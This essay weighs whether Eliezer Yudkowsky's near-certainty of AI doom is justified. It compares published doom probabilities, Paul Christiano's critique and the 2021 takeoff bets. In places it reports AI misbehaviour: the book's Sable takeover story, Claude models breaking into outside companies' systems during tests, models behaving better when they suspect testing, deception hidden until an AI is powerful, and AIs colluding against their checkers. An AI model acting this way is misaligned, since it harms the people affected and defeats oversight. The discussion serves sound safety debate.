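# Is Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence in AI doom justified?

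## What Yudkowsky claims and which probabilities have been published

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has argued for about twenty years that advanced artificial intelligence will end human life. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and did as much as anyone to start the field of AI safety. Much of that field works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all mental tasks, and that companies are on course to build one anyway.

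Paul Christiano also works on alignment and shares much of Yudkowsky's worry. He was a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before he founded the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit. In June 2022 he published a long reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which mainly accused him of overconfidence. Overconfidence means holding credences, the probabilities a person assigns to claims, that are more extreme than the person's evidence or past accuracy supports. The charge can be right even if AI is very dangerous, just as someone who puts the chance of rain at 99.5% when the clouds justify 60% is overconfident but should still take an umbrella.

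### The claim and its condition

Yudkowsky has stated his view in several forms, which rest on different assumptions. The bleakest is an April 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should aim for a more dignified end. Some readers took the essay for an April Fools' joke, but Yudkowsky endorsed a clarification that only the title and one answer were joking. The essay forecasts what will actually happen, including how companies will behave as well as how hard the engineering will be. Yudkowsky expected that even if the more careful laboratories backed off, Facebook's would destroy the world about a year later.

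Two months later, Yudkowsky (2022) listed in *AGI Ruin* several dozen reasons to expect death from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do whatever a human mind can. He said he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, without proof that it was safe or agreement about human values. He wrote that nearly all the difficulty lies in making it less than nearly certain that everyone dies, and that anyone who managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

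He also denied that alignment is impossible. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, and that ordinary science would also succeed given a century of unlimited retries. He argued that humanity won't get those retries, because a failure on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everybody, would leave nobody to learn from it. He claimed in the list that people are not on course to solve alignment in time for that try.

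MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if superintelligence is built with roughly today's methods and understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, kept the condition but dropped the hedge. They wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A credence of 80% would fit "expected outcome" but not "will die".

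The condition matters because two different probabilities are in play. Let B stand for "somebody builds superintelligence with roughly present methods", and read the upright bar as "given":

P(extinction) = P(B) × P(extinction | B) + P(not B) × P(extinction | not B)

The book's sentence is about P(extinction | B), the probability of extinction if B happens. Suppose that probability is 99%, a treaty has a 30% chance of preventing B, and humanity is safe if the treaty works. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%. A person can therefore be nearly certain of the conditional claim but much less certain that everyone will die.

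In 2022 Yudkowsky put both the conditional and unconditional probabilities of doom near 100%, because he saw almost no prospect of a halt. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that graphics processors are everywhere and that, within two years of the leading developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. Such a stop has since become MIRI's policy, and the institute now maintains that a sufficiently aggressive response by governments can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky's technical arguments therefore bear on the conditional probability, while the unconditional one depends largely on politics, where he has no special standing.

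### Yudkowsky's own numbers

"P(doom)" is an informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Yudkowsky has a reputation for having the highest p(doom), but few of his figures are on record. The best known comes from Kevin Roose's September 2025 profile in the New York Times, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*. Roose recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. The remark is known through Roose's recollection and included no deadline or condition.

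In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky recalls an earlier time when he thought the chance of survival was roughly 50% and was working his hardest. He does not say which years he means. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed well-known figures' estimates of the chance of doom in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, but wrote only that Yudkowsky "seems to think" it is above 90%.

Yudkowsky himself wishes people would stop asking. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he gives five objections:

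- A useful probability of doom depends on what people do, so it should come with an action attached.
- Two people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of how things will go.
- The underlying intuitions are rough, and forcing them into numerical form may damage one's thinking.
- Most people lack the training in calibration that would make their number mean anything.
- In practice the number works as a badge of identity, like an astrological sign.

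He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Readers of the thread replied that this question also involves an unstated probability, since no policy reduces the risk to zero and he does not say whether "prevent" means a remaining risk of 10% or 1%. That reply seems right. His first two objections are also sound and apply to every figure below, but they do not answer Christiano, because writing that everyone will die expresses an extreme credence even without a percentage.

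In the same exchange, a reader traced the fashion for p(doom) to "Death with Dignity", which expresses the chance of survival in logarithms of odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about changes in those odds and did not try to give an absolute number. That is strictly correct, but in the essay he also calls survival "unattainable" and says that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". Readers had grounds for inferring a figure from this because, read literally, a chance that still rounds to 0% after doubling is below a quarter of one per cent.

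Yudkowsky's public statements in 2026 have been more about action. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, reviewed a year in which AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and by July were hacking other companies. They asked for "all hands on deck", which is less resigned than Yudkowsky sounded in 2022. Soares has been more willing to give odds. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity does not have ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, a report for Fortune. This is consistent with the book, since someone can be nearly certain about what superintelligence would do and still be very unsure whether anyone will build it by 2036.

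### Other people's numbers

In 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for several outcomes, taking more care than most to say what each one refers to. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, meaning a future in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. This was made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that those AIs build. A takeover need not kill anyone, and he put the chance that most humans die because of one at 11%. He added 9% for most humans dying from war, terrorism and other upheavals around the arrival of powerful AI, for a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of that arrival. His largest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. This is the sum of the 22%, the 9% and another 15% for disasters such as a permanent dystopia.

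He warned readers to treat all of these as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. In the discussion that followed, he said he thought human-built systems would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody made any effort to avoid it, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent supposition. Earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* from August 2019, he spoke of "10% doominess". He explained, when asked, that this meant failures of alignment make the future 10% worse in expectation, which is different from a 10% probability of catastrophe.

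In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace said 5–10%, according to Alexander's list. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. Their estimates are much lower. They put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

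| Whose figure | Figure | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as Roose recalls in DT Next | 99.5% | AI kills the person he is speaking to | none given |
| Soares, October 2026, in Gioino | over 50% | humanity comes to an end | ten years |
| Hubinger, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover, deadly or not | none; nearly all of it within ten years of powerful AI |
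| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die, from any of several causes | ten years from powerful AI |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | ten years from powerful AI |
| Christiano, 2023 | about 50% | human-built AI takes over | if nobody tries to avoid it |
| Median machine-learning researcher, in Alexander's list | 5–10% | risk from AI, not further defined | none given |
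| AI forecasters, in Harford | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | by 2050 |

Few rows in the table describe the same event, so the difference between two probabilities usually doesn't measure a disagreement. Christiano's own answers range from 20% to 50% without any change of mind. A few comparisons are still valid. Anything that kills all humans by 2036 also kills a billion people by 2050, so the AI forecasters' probability for the billion deaths should be at least as high as Hubinger's for the death of all humans. It is less than half as high, so they do disagree. Soares and Hubinger use the same deadline for nearly the same event, but both gave only lower bounds, and a credence of 99.5% would be consistent with both.

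Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist, doubts that such numbers are worth exchanging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting respectable by requiring a precisely defined outcome and a deadline, so that forecasts could be checked. Harford points out that waiting to check is a poor method when the outcome is everyone's death. He also thinks people often issue forecasts to make small talk, get attention or build a reputation. Even an accurate forecast can overlook what matters, he argues, as when a maker of mainframe computers correctly forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider laptops. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, calling 10% "not unreasonable" while adding that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Hinton's own estimates have varied, which supports his point. MIRI quotes him in April 2024 putting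 the existential threat above 50%.

Harford sees promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, which people can observe and score, and using those forecasts to inform estimates of the large one. Yudkowsky would resist this inference, because he argues in *AGI Ruin* that many of the problems of a superintelligence will not show up in weaker systems. If so, people would learn little about the first critical try from a run of minor accidents or a lack of them. Recht (2026), a harsher critic, accuses forecasters of doom of "illusory objectivity" in *The Doom Franchise* and likens them to the 1970s modellers who predicted collapse from overpopulation. This criticism fits elaborate simulations better than Yudkowsky, who offers an argument and gives a round number when pressed.

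### How much evidence 99.5% requires

Anyone who states even a rough probability is committed to being right about that often on such claims. Calibration is the match between a person's stated probabilities and how often such claims come true. If a person is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims they call 90% likely come true, and only about one in 200 of the claims they call 99.5% likely turns out false.

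The difference between those two levels is easier to see in odds, which are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 99.5% is 199 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by how much likelier that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and one bit of evidence doubles them. Starting from even odds, it takes log₂ 9 bits, about 3.2, to reach 90% and log₂ 199 bits, about 7.6, to reach 99.5%. Moving from 90% to 99.5% therefore takes more evidence than moving from 50% to 90%. Bits add up only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so ten arguments that all rest on one doubtful premise give little more support than the premise itself.

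Christiano gives a 50% probability of AI takeover if nobody tries to prevent it. Takeover is a milder outcome than the extinction the book predicts, since people may survive it, but 7.6 bits is a reasonable first estimate of how much evidence Yudkowsky would need to persuade him.

### What Christiano grants

Christiano opens *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with nineteen points of agreement. He writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup with little opportunity to resist. There may be no agreed warning beforehand, and even with one, the world might well respond uselessly; the COVID pandemic made him less confident that humanity would respond well to such a threat. He thinks that once AI has a large impact, the world is more likely to become unrecognisable within years than decades, and it could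 take only months. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He also thinks no current plan has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of revision.

Yudkowsky and Christiano still differ by several bits, which Christiano attributes to a disagreement about how much anyone can know at present. In 2023 he wrote that he had equally little sympathy for confidence that takeover will be a real and stubborn problem and for confidence that it won't.

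Christiano writes that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He adds that Yudkowsky has not engaged with the most serious hopes for solving alignment, and that anyone assessing the probability of doom would need to address them.

Much of Yudkowsky's case seems to Christiano to rest on intuitions that Yudkowsky believes the last twenty years have confirmed. If they have, Christiano argued, Yudkowsky should be able to make systematically better predictions than people who lack those intuitions. Christiano had already looked for bets with him in 2021, and he offered to forecast any question Yudkowsky thought would show the difference. If there are no such questions, Christiano said, people should be very sceptical that those twenty years provided much evidence.

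## Whether his arguments support near-certainty

Good reasons to worry about AI doom may not justify 99% confidence in it, and Christiano's objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is mostly about this gap. He first criticizes how Yudkowsky argues from an AI's behavior in training to its behavior when it is far more capable and in new circumstances. He thinks many of Yudkowsky's points here are roughly right but much too sloppy to support a conclusion several inferences away. The questions are subtle, and researchers mostly don't know the answers yet. Christiano has the same complaint about Yudkowsky's reasoning on why AIs with very different goals would all seek power.

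Uncertainty compounds over a chain like this. If a conclusion needs five steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 59% likely. To be 99.5% sure of the conclusion, a person would have to be 99.9% sure of every step.

Christiano points out that any one of several hopes for alignment could be enough. Ordinary training might work better than pessimists fear, somebody might invent a better method, or AI systems might help to find one. Someone who is 99.5% sure of doom has to expect all of these to fail. If there were three independent and equally likely routes to success, each could have at most about a 1 in 600 chance of working.

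He also accuses Yudkowsky of treating a failed attempt as a failed idea. A hopeful researcher claims that there is at least one way to make a technique useful for alignment. Showing that one version would fail does not refute this claim, which is false only if every version that future researchers could try would fail too. One of Christiano's examples is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for corrigibility and did not find one. Christiano considers this only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has put very little effort into alignment and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

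Yudkowsky accepts more readily that a future AI could find an unforeseen way to cause trouble than that people could find an unforeseen solution. He could answer that a superintelligence searches far better than people do, and that people have a deadline. Both points are fair, and they reduce the number of solutions that would help, since researchers must find one in time and companies must use it. But they don't show that no such solution exists, which is roughly what 99.5% confidence requires.

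Christiano further objects that *AGI Ruin* doesn't address the strongest proposals. Yudkowsky warns, for example, that AIs meant to check one another would cooperate against people instead. Christiano answers that developers needn't rely on the AIs' incentives, because they can use training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals. To defeat this idea, Yudkowsky has to argue both that the AIs would cooperate and that nothing people can verify and train for would work as a check. Christiano says Yudkowsky jumps between these two claims. He also doubts that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test by stating his opponents' views so well that they would take him for one of their own.

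Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky, agreed in the comments on the post, writing that Yudkowsky was not doing the kind of reasoning that could justify his confidence. Yudkowsky had often told him that these ideas were hard to explain, and Ngo thought that someone who understood them well enough to be so sure would find them easier to explain. Ngo still valued the intuitions and wanted people who shared them to work them out in detail, perhaps with toy models.

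Yudkowsky's replies in the thread were brief. The most substantial one concerned AIs that learn by imitating human thought. He agreed that developers can train powerful systems this way, but said that in the limit they get an optimiser that has worked out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that it matters whether an optimiser with the wrong aims appears before or after AI becomes superhuman. He thought Yudkowsky had given little argument about that, and that 50% was a more reasonable starting point. Yudkowsky may well be right about the limit, but it doesn't follow that doom will come in the relevant period.

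Christiano's list leaves out a better defence of Yudkowsky's confidence. If engineers overlook something in a rocket's design, the mistake is much more likely to blow the rocket up than to save fuel. Yudkowsky argues that a good future is similarly hard to reach by accident, so ignorance about AI should lower people's hopes. A later reviewer of Christiano's post, who also found Yudkowsky overconfident, credited Yudkowsky with this argument and criticised the omission. The argument does show that "researchers mostly don't know" is a poor reason for comfort. But the danger from an overlooked mistake depends on how much engineers can learn from tests before a crewed launch.

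### What the 2025 book left open

Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Lawfare, a legal and security publication, and concluded that the book does not close the gap between their arguments and near-certainty. He thinks, as he writes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that they leave unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

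On the second of these, the book tells a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus notes that people could stop Sable at every obstacle it gets past, with tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories or with cheap AI models that watch for signs of malice. He also finds it implausible that, when an AI is clever enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the pandemic. By the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators were testing leading models and companies were publishing accounts of how their models had failed. This supports Kraus's point about the story, though the failures were real.

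In a January 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky that was recorded but never released, the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, counts his old arguments among the first-layer objections, which come to mind immediately and already have well-known answers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this one with a chess program, which defends its pieces and lays traps just as it would if it wanted to win. Gowers came to their book as a reluctant outsider, and found it better than he had expected and useful for organising his thoughts. He hopes to nudge readers towards taking the risk seriously, but is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of it. The book can overcome first-layer objections, as it did with him, without establishing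 anything close to 99%.

### Learning before the first critical try

Christiano accepts that developers must get alignment right the first time a system could kill everyone. But he thinks they can learn from failures before then, and says Yudkowsky often treats the first claim as if it ruled this out. Yudkowsky's strongest example is deception, where an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending, and its good behaviour hides every other fault. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can see the other faults and work on them, and if they never do, the other faults make no difference because everyone dies anyway.

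In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare trusting such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars after trials on Earth. Kraus sees no reason to expect such a sharp difference between the two unless machine intelligence jumps at some threshold, and whether it would is disputed.

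By 2026 researchers had real failures to learn from. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In four other cases Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, along with the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in its documentation for earlier models.

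So the faults showed up early, as Christiano would expect, and researchers recognised them. But Anthropic knew about them and some of its models still broke into other people's systems, which is closer to what Yudkowsky would expect. Christiano's view allows for this too, because he thinks companies' freedom to press ahead without solving alignment makes the institutional problem vastly harder and affects the scientific problem much less.

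Anthropic also had trouble finding the failures. Its initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four break-ins, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute replayed its own scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

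In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument that misalignment posed little risk of catastrophe. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

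METR's finding partly supports Yudkowsky. If today's models are safe because they are weak, their record is little evidence about stronger ones. But evaluators would probably be unable to rule out misalignment whether alignment was nearly impossible or just unfinished. Because the finding is about equally likely on both views, it does little to favour either, and it weakens the case for reassurance more than it supports near-certainty of doom.

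### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability researchers try to understand what a model is doing by studying its internal workings. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help with this, but reply that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. In 2022 Christiano said that Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and knew little about the field. Christiano agreed that the work looked hard, and said he might have sympathised if Yudkowsky had claimed only moderate confidence.

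Since then, two leading teams have moved away from the field's most ambitious goal, reverse-engineering models. Google DeepMind's team turned to more immediate problems in 2025 (Nanda, Engels, Conmy et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team had wanted to break models down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour, but a complete account proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months.

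This counts in favour of Yudkowsky's pessimism about full understanding. The need for interpretability is also growing. Overseers rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

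The same update also illustrates Christiano's existential quantifier. While one approach stalled, Anthropic's researchers made progress with another, which translates a model's internal activity into text. The company now builds monitors for its deployed models on such tools. A critic who had refuted only the first approach in 2022 would have been wrong to dismiss the whole field on that basis. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so Anthropic may find faults faster than it can repair them, which is the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares raised.

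### Using AI to align AI

Christiano expects AI to become useful for research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time it can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. People would have to check its work, but in nearly every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to discover how to align a superintelligence would itself be too smart and dangerous to trust. They also claim that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's argument for this from a podcast. Yudkowsky said that people who care about the subject had been unable for ten years to decide whether to believe him or Christiano, although both are honest and human, and that they would do worse with advice from an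 alien mind that might be lying. Harms adds that checking 90% of an alignment plan is like checking 90% of a bank's software, because an adversary needs only one hole.

The long stalemate is good evidence that people struggle to judge abstract arguments about alignment. It is weaker evidence that they would struggle to judge research whose results they can test, such as a tool for catching misbehaviour. Yudkowsky's worry is most convincing at the last step, when nobody can safely test a plan on a real superintelligence.

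Events have so far followed the order Christiano expected. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating research. But AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because developers can easily measure whether a model has become more capable, while "better aligned" is much harder to define. Outsiders cannot settle this question from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

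AI has helped with one safety task. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins to about 481 million transcripts, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. That helped find problems, but Yudkowsky's doubts are mainly about whether AI can help fix them. Kraus concludes only that it seems hard to rule out a period in which AI is capable enough to offer useful insights and aligned enough not to murder people. Anyone who is nearly certain of doom has to reject even this modest claim.

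### A chain of five estimates

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed the book and tried to quantify the whole argument. He listed five ways humanity might escape and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Harms reproduces the list in a long reply.

| Possible escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
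| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods arrive in time | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| Superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Catastrophe requires all five to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one fully accounts for the failures before it. If ordinary training has failed, alignment must be harder than many people hoped, so better methods are less likely to work. If their chance of failure rises from 30% to 70%, and the chance that nobody shuts AI down rises from 40% to 60%, the total becomes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 9%. In the extreme case, whatever defeats ordinary training also defeats better methods and any attempt at a shutdown, and the total is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%.

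Steps that fail together can therefore raise the estimate about eightfold, but not to 99%, because ordinary training still prevents catastrophe in 70% of the cases where somebody builds superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky has to put that 70% close to zero. The blogger bases the 70% largely on the good behaviour of existing models. Harms replies that these models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm, and that training on human approval teaches an AI to tell people what they want to hear. METR's judgement that risk was low mainly because capability was limited gives Harms some support, but not enough to bring the figure near zero.

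Yudkowsky calls the mistake he sees in such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". As Harms explains it, people don't revise the later probabilities enough after supposing that the earlier stages have happened, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Harms finds all three faults in the blogger's estimate. For instance, the blogger counts training by reward among the better methods after already supposing, in the previous step, that such training failed. Harms would keep only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. The book's claim concerns the second. If somebody builds superintelligence and nobody shuts it down, the blogger's remaining figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7%.

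The same fallacy can exaggerate danger. Harms gives the example of someone who assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and concludes that there is a 63% chance it kills everyone. *AGI Ruin* can lead readers to a similar mistake. Yudkowsky lists several dozen obstacles, and survival looks hopeless to a reader who assumes humanity must clear each one separately. But overcoming one obstacle should raise the estimated chance of overcoming the next. If researchers solved the problem of AI deception, for example, they could then see the remaining faults. Some routes might also avoid several obstacles at once.

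Yudkowsky does not multiply probabilities in the list, and he could reply that the obstacles have a common cause, such as how little anyone understands these systems, so people would tend to fail at all of them together. That reply avoids the fallacy, but his conclusion then depends heavily on the premise that nobody will learn enough about these systems in time, and he would need to be almost certain of it.

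Harms defends MIRI's pessimism as the result of years spent looking for solutions and finding none. He doesn't think one short introductory book should make a non-expert as pessimistic as its authors. He guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, though he says Yudkowsky does not endorse any such number. Harms grants that it is fair to call Yudkowsky overconfident, but says the same is true of anyone who puts the chance of doom below 5% if superintelligence is built, unless they are simply uninformed.

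## The 2021 attempt to settle the dispute by bets

How much people can learn before the first critical try depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. Researchers will have dangerous but beatable systems to study if takeoff lasts years, but not if it lasts days. Christiano expects a slow takeoff and Yudkowsky an abrupt one, and in late 2021 they spent several long online conversations looking for a bet that would show who was right.

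### Two pictures of takeoff

Christiano had set out his view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and a four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than current growth. He reasoned that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one, which will still be worth a lot of money. He expected that by then investors would have put trillions of dollars into the field, and that no company would get far ahead with an idea everyone else had overlooked. He also expected AI to speed up AI research in stages. It might make the whole field twice as fast, then double the speed again after six months, and again after another three.

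In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line, then debated it live with Christiano (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He argued that a technology with 95% of the necessary parts might have less than 10% of the effect. For example, a chain reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but runs away if it produces 1.001. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

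Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful and will take the easy gains early. Yudkowsky thought the example still proved that a small change in design can unlock a huge range of abilities. He added that weaker AIs might barely affect the economy, because regulators would delay the houses and medicines those AIs made possible. He also said that an AI that could partly hide its intentions would wait until it could hide them completely.

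Both men's positions were less absolute than this suggests. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky also considered slower scenarios, but repeatedly answered that everyone still dies in them. Showing that takeoff would be slow would therefore not have been enough to refute his prediction of doom, though it would have made Christiano's hopes of learning from weaker systems more plausible.

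### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano wanted bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprised people with views like Christiano's. Christiano argued that anyone who says this has to state in advance what they expect. He offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology and let Yudkowsky choose. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could publish his own forecasts for the next five years and get credit if they came true, whether or not anybody had disagreed.

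Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to disagree about over the next five years. Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world started to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ended the world smoothly. Both would forecast the near future by extending current trends. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, to roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. He was willing to consider betting against one specific path by taking "literally anything else", but they never agreed on how to measure a jump.

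Where they did disagree, Yudkowsky often had no way to collect on a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before doom, and Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky couldn't win a bet on this until doom arrived.

Yudkowsky later listed three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: the world economy doubling in four years, a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he thought a $10 trillion run would come only after humanity had already faced the risk from misaligned AI. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of real economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could win early if the end seemed too close for four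 such years to happen first, but Christiano admitted that a payout right before the end was unsatisfying.

A bet on doom can avoid this problem by paying the pessimist in advance, so that he can spend the money before any catastrophe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. But accepting these terms is only weak evidence of how strongly he believes in doom. If the world survives, he will have borrowed at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which some people would accept without expecting any catastrophe. Onlookers also learn nothing from the bet until 2030.

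In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found evidence against Paul Christiano's view that made a bet unnecessary. An AI called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), he said that the result, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. By one outside estimate, a comparable version of MuZero, an earlier system from Google's DeepMind, would have needed about four times as much play to do as well.

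Christiano did not change his view. He roughly guessed that the field had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, so another fourfold gain did not greatly surprise him. Few people were working on the problem, and it had almost no economic value. He said that nobody could win much by citing isolated events he would have given perhaps a 10% chance, unless they also counted all the times nothing dramatic happened.

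Yudkowsky answered that AGI might come from just such a neglected area, and on this the two really disagreed. Christiano agreed that his view depended on powerful AI coming from a line of research with far more investment than language models had in 2021. He said his view would be seriously challenged if someone built a big, valuable application from a clever idea in an uncrowded field, but this still didn't give them anything to bet on.

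### The olympiad prediction

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a testable disagreement in the comments on the September transcript. It was about how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" if one did so in 2024, while Christiano put the chance at about 1%. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%.

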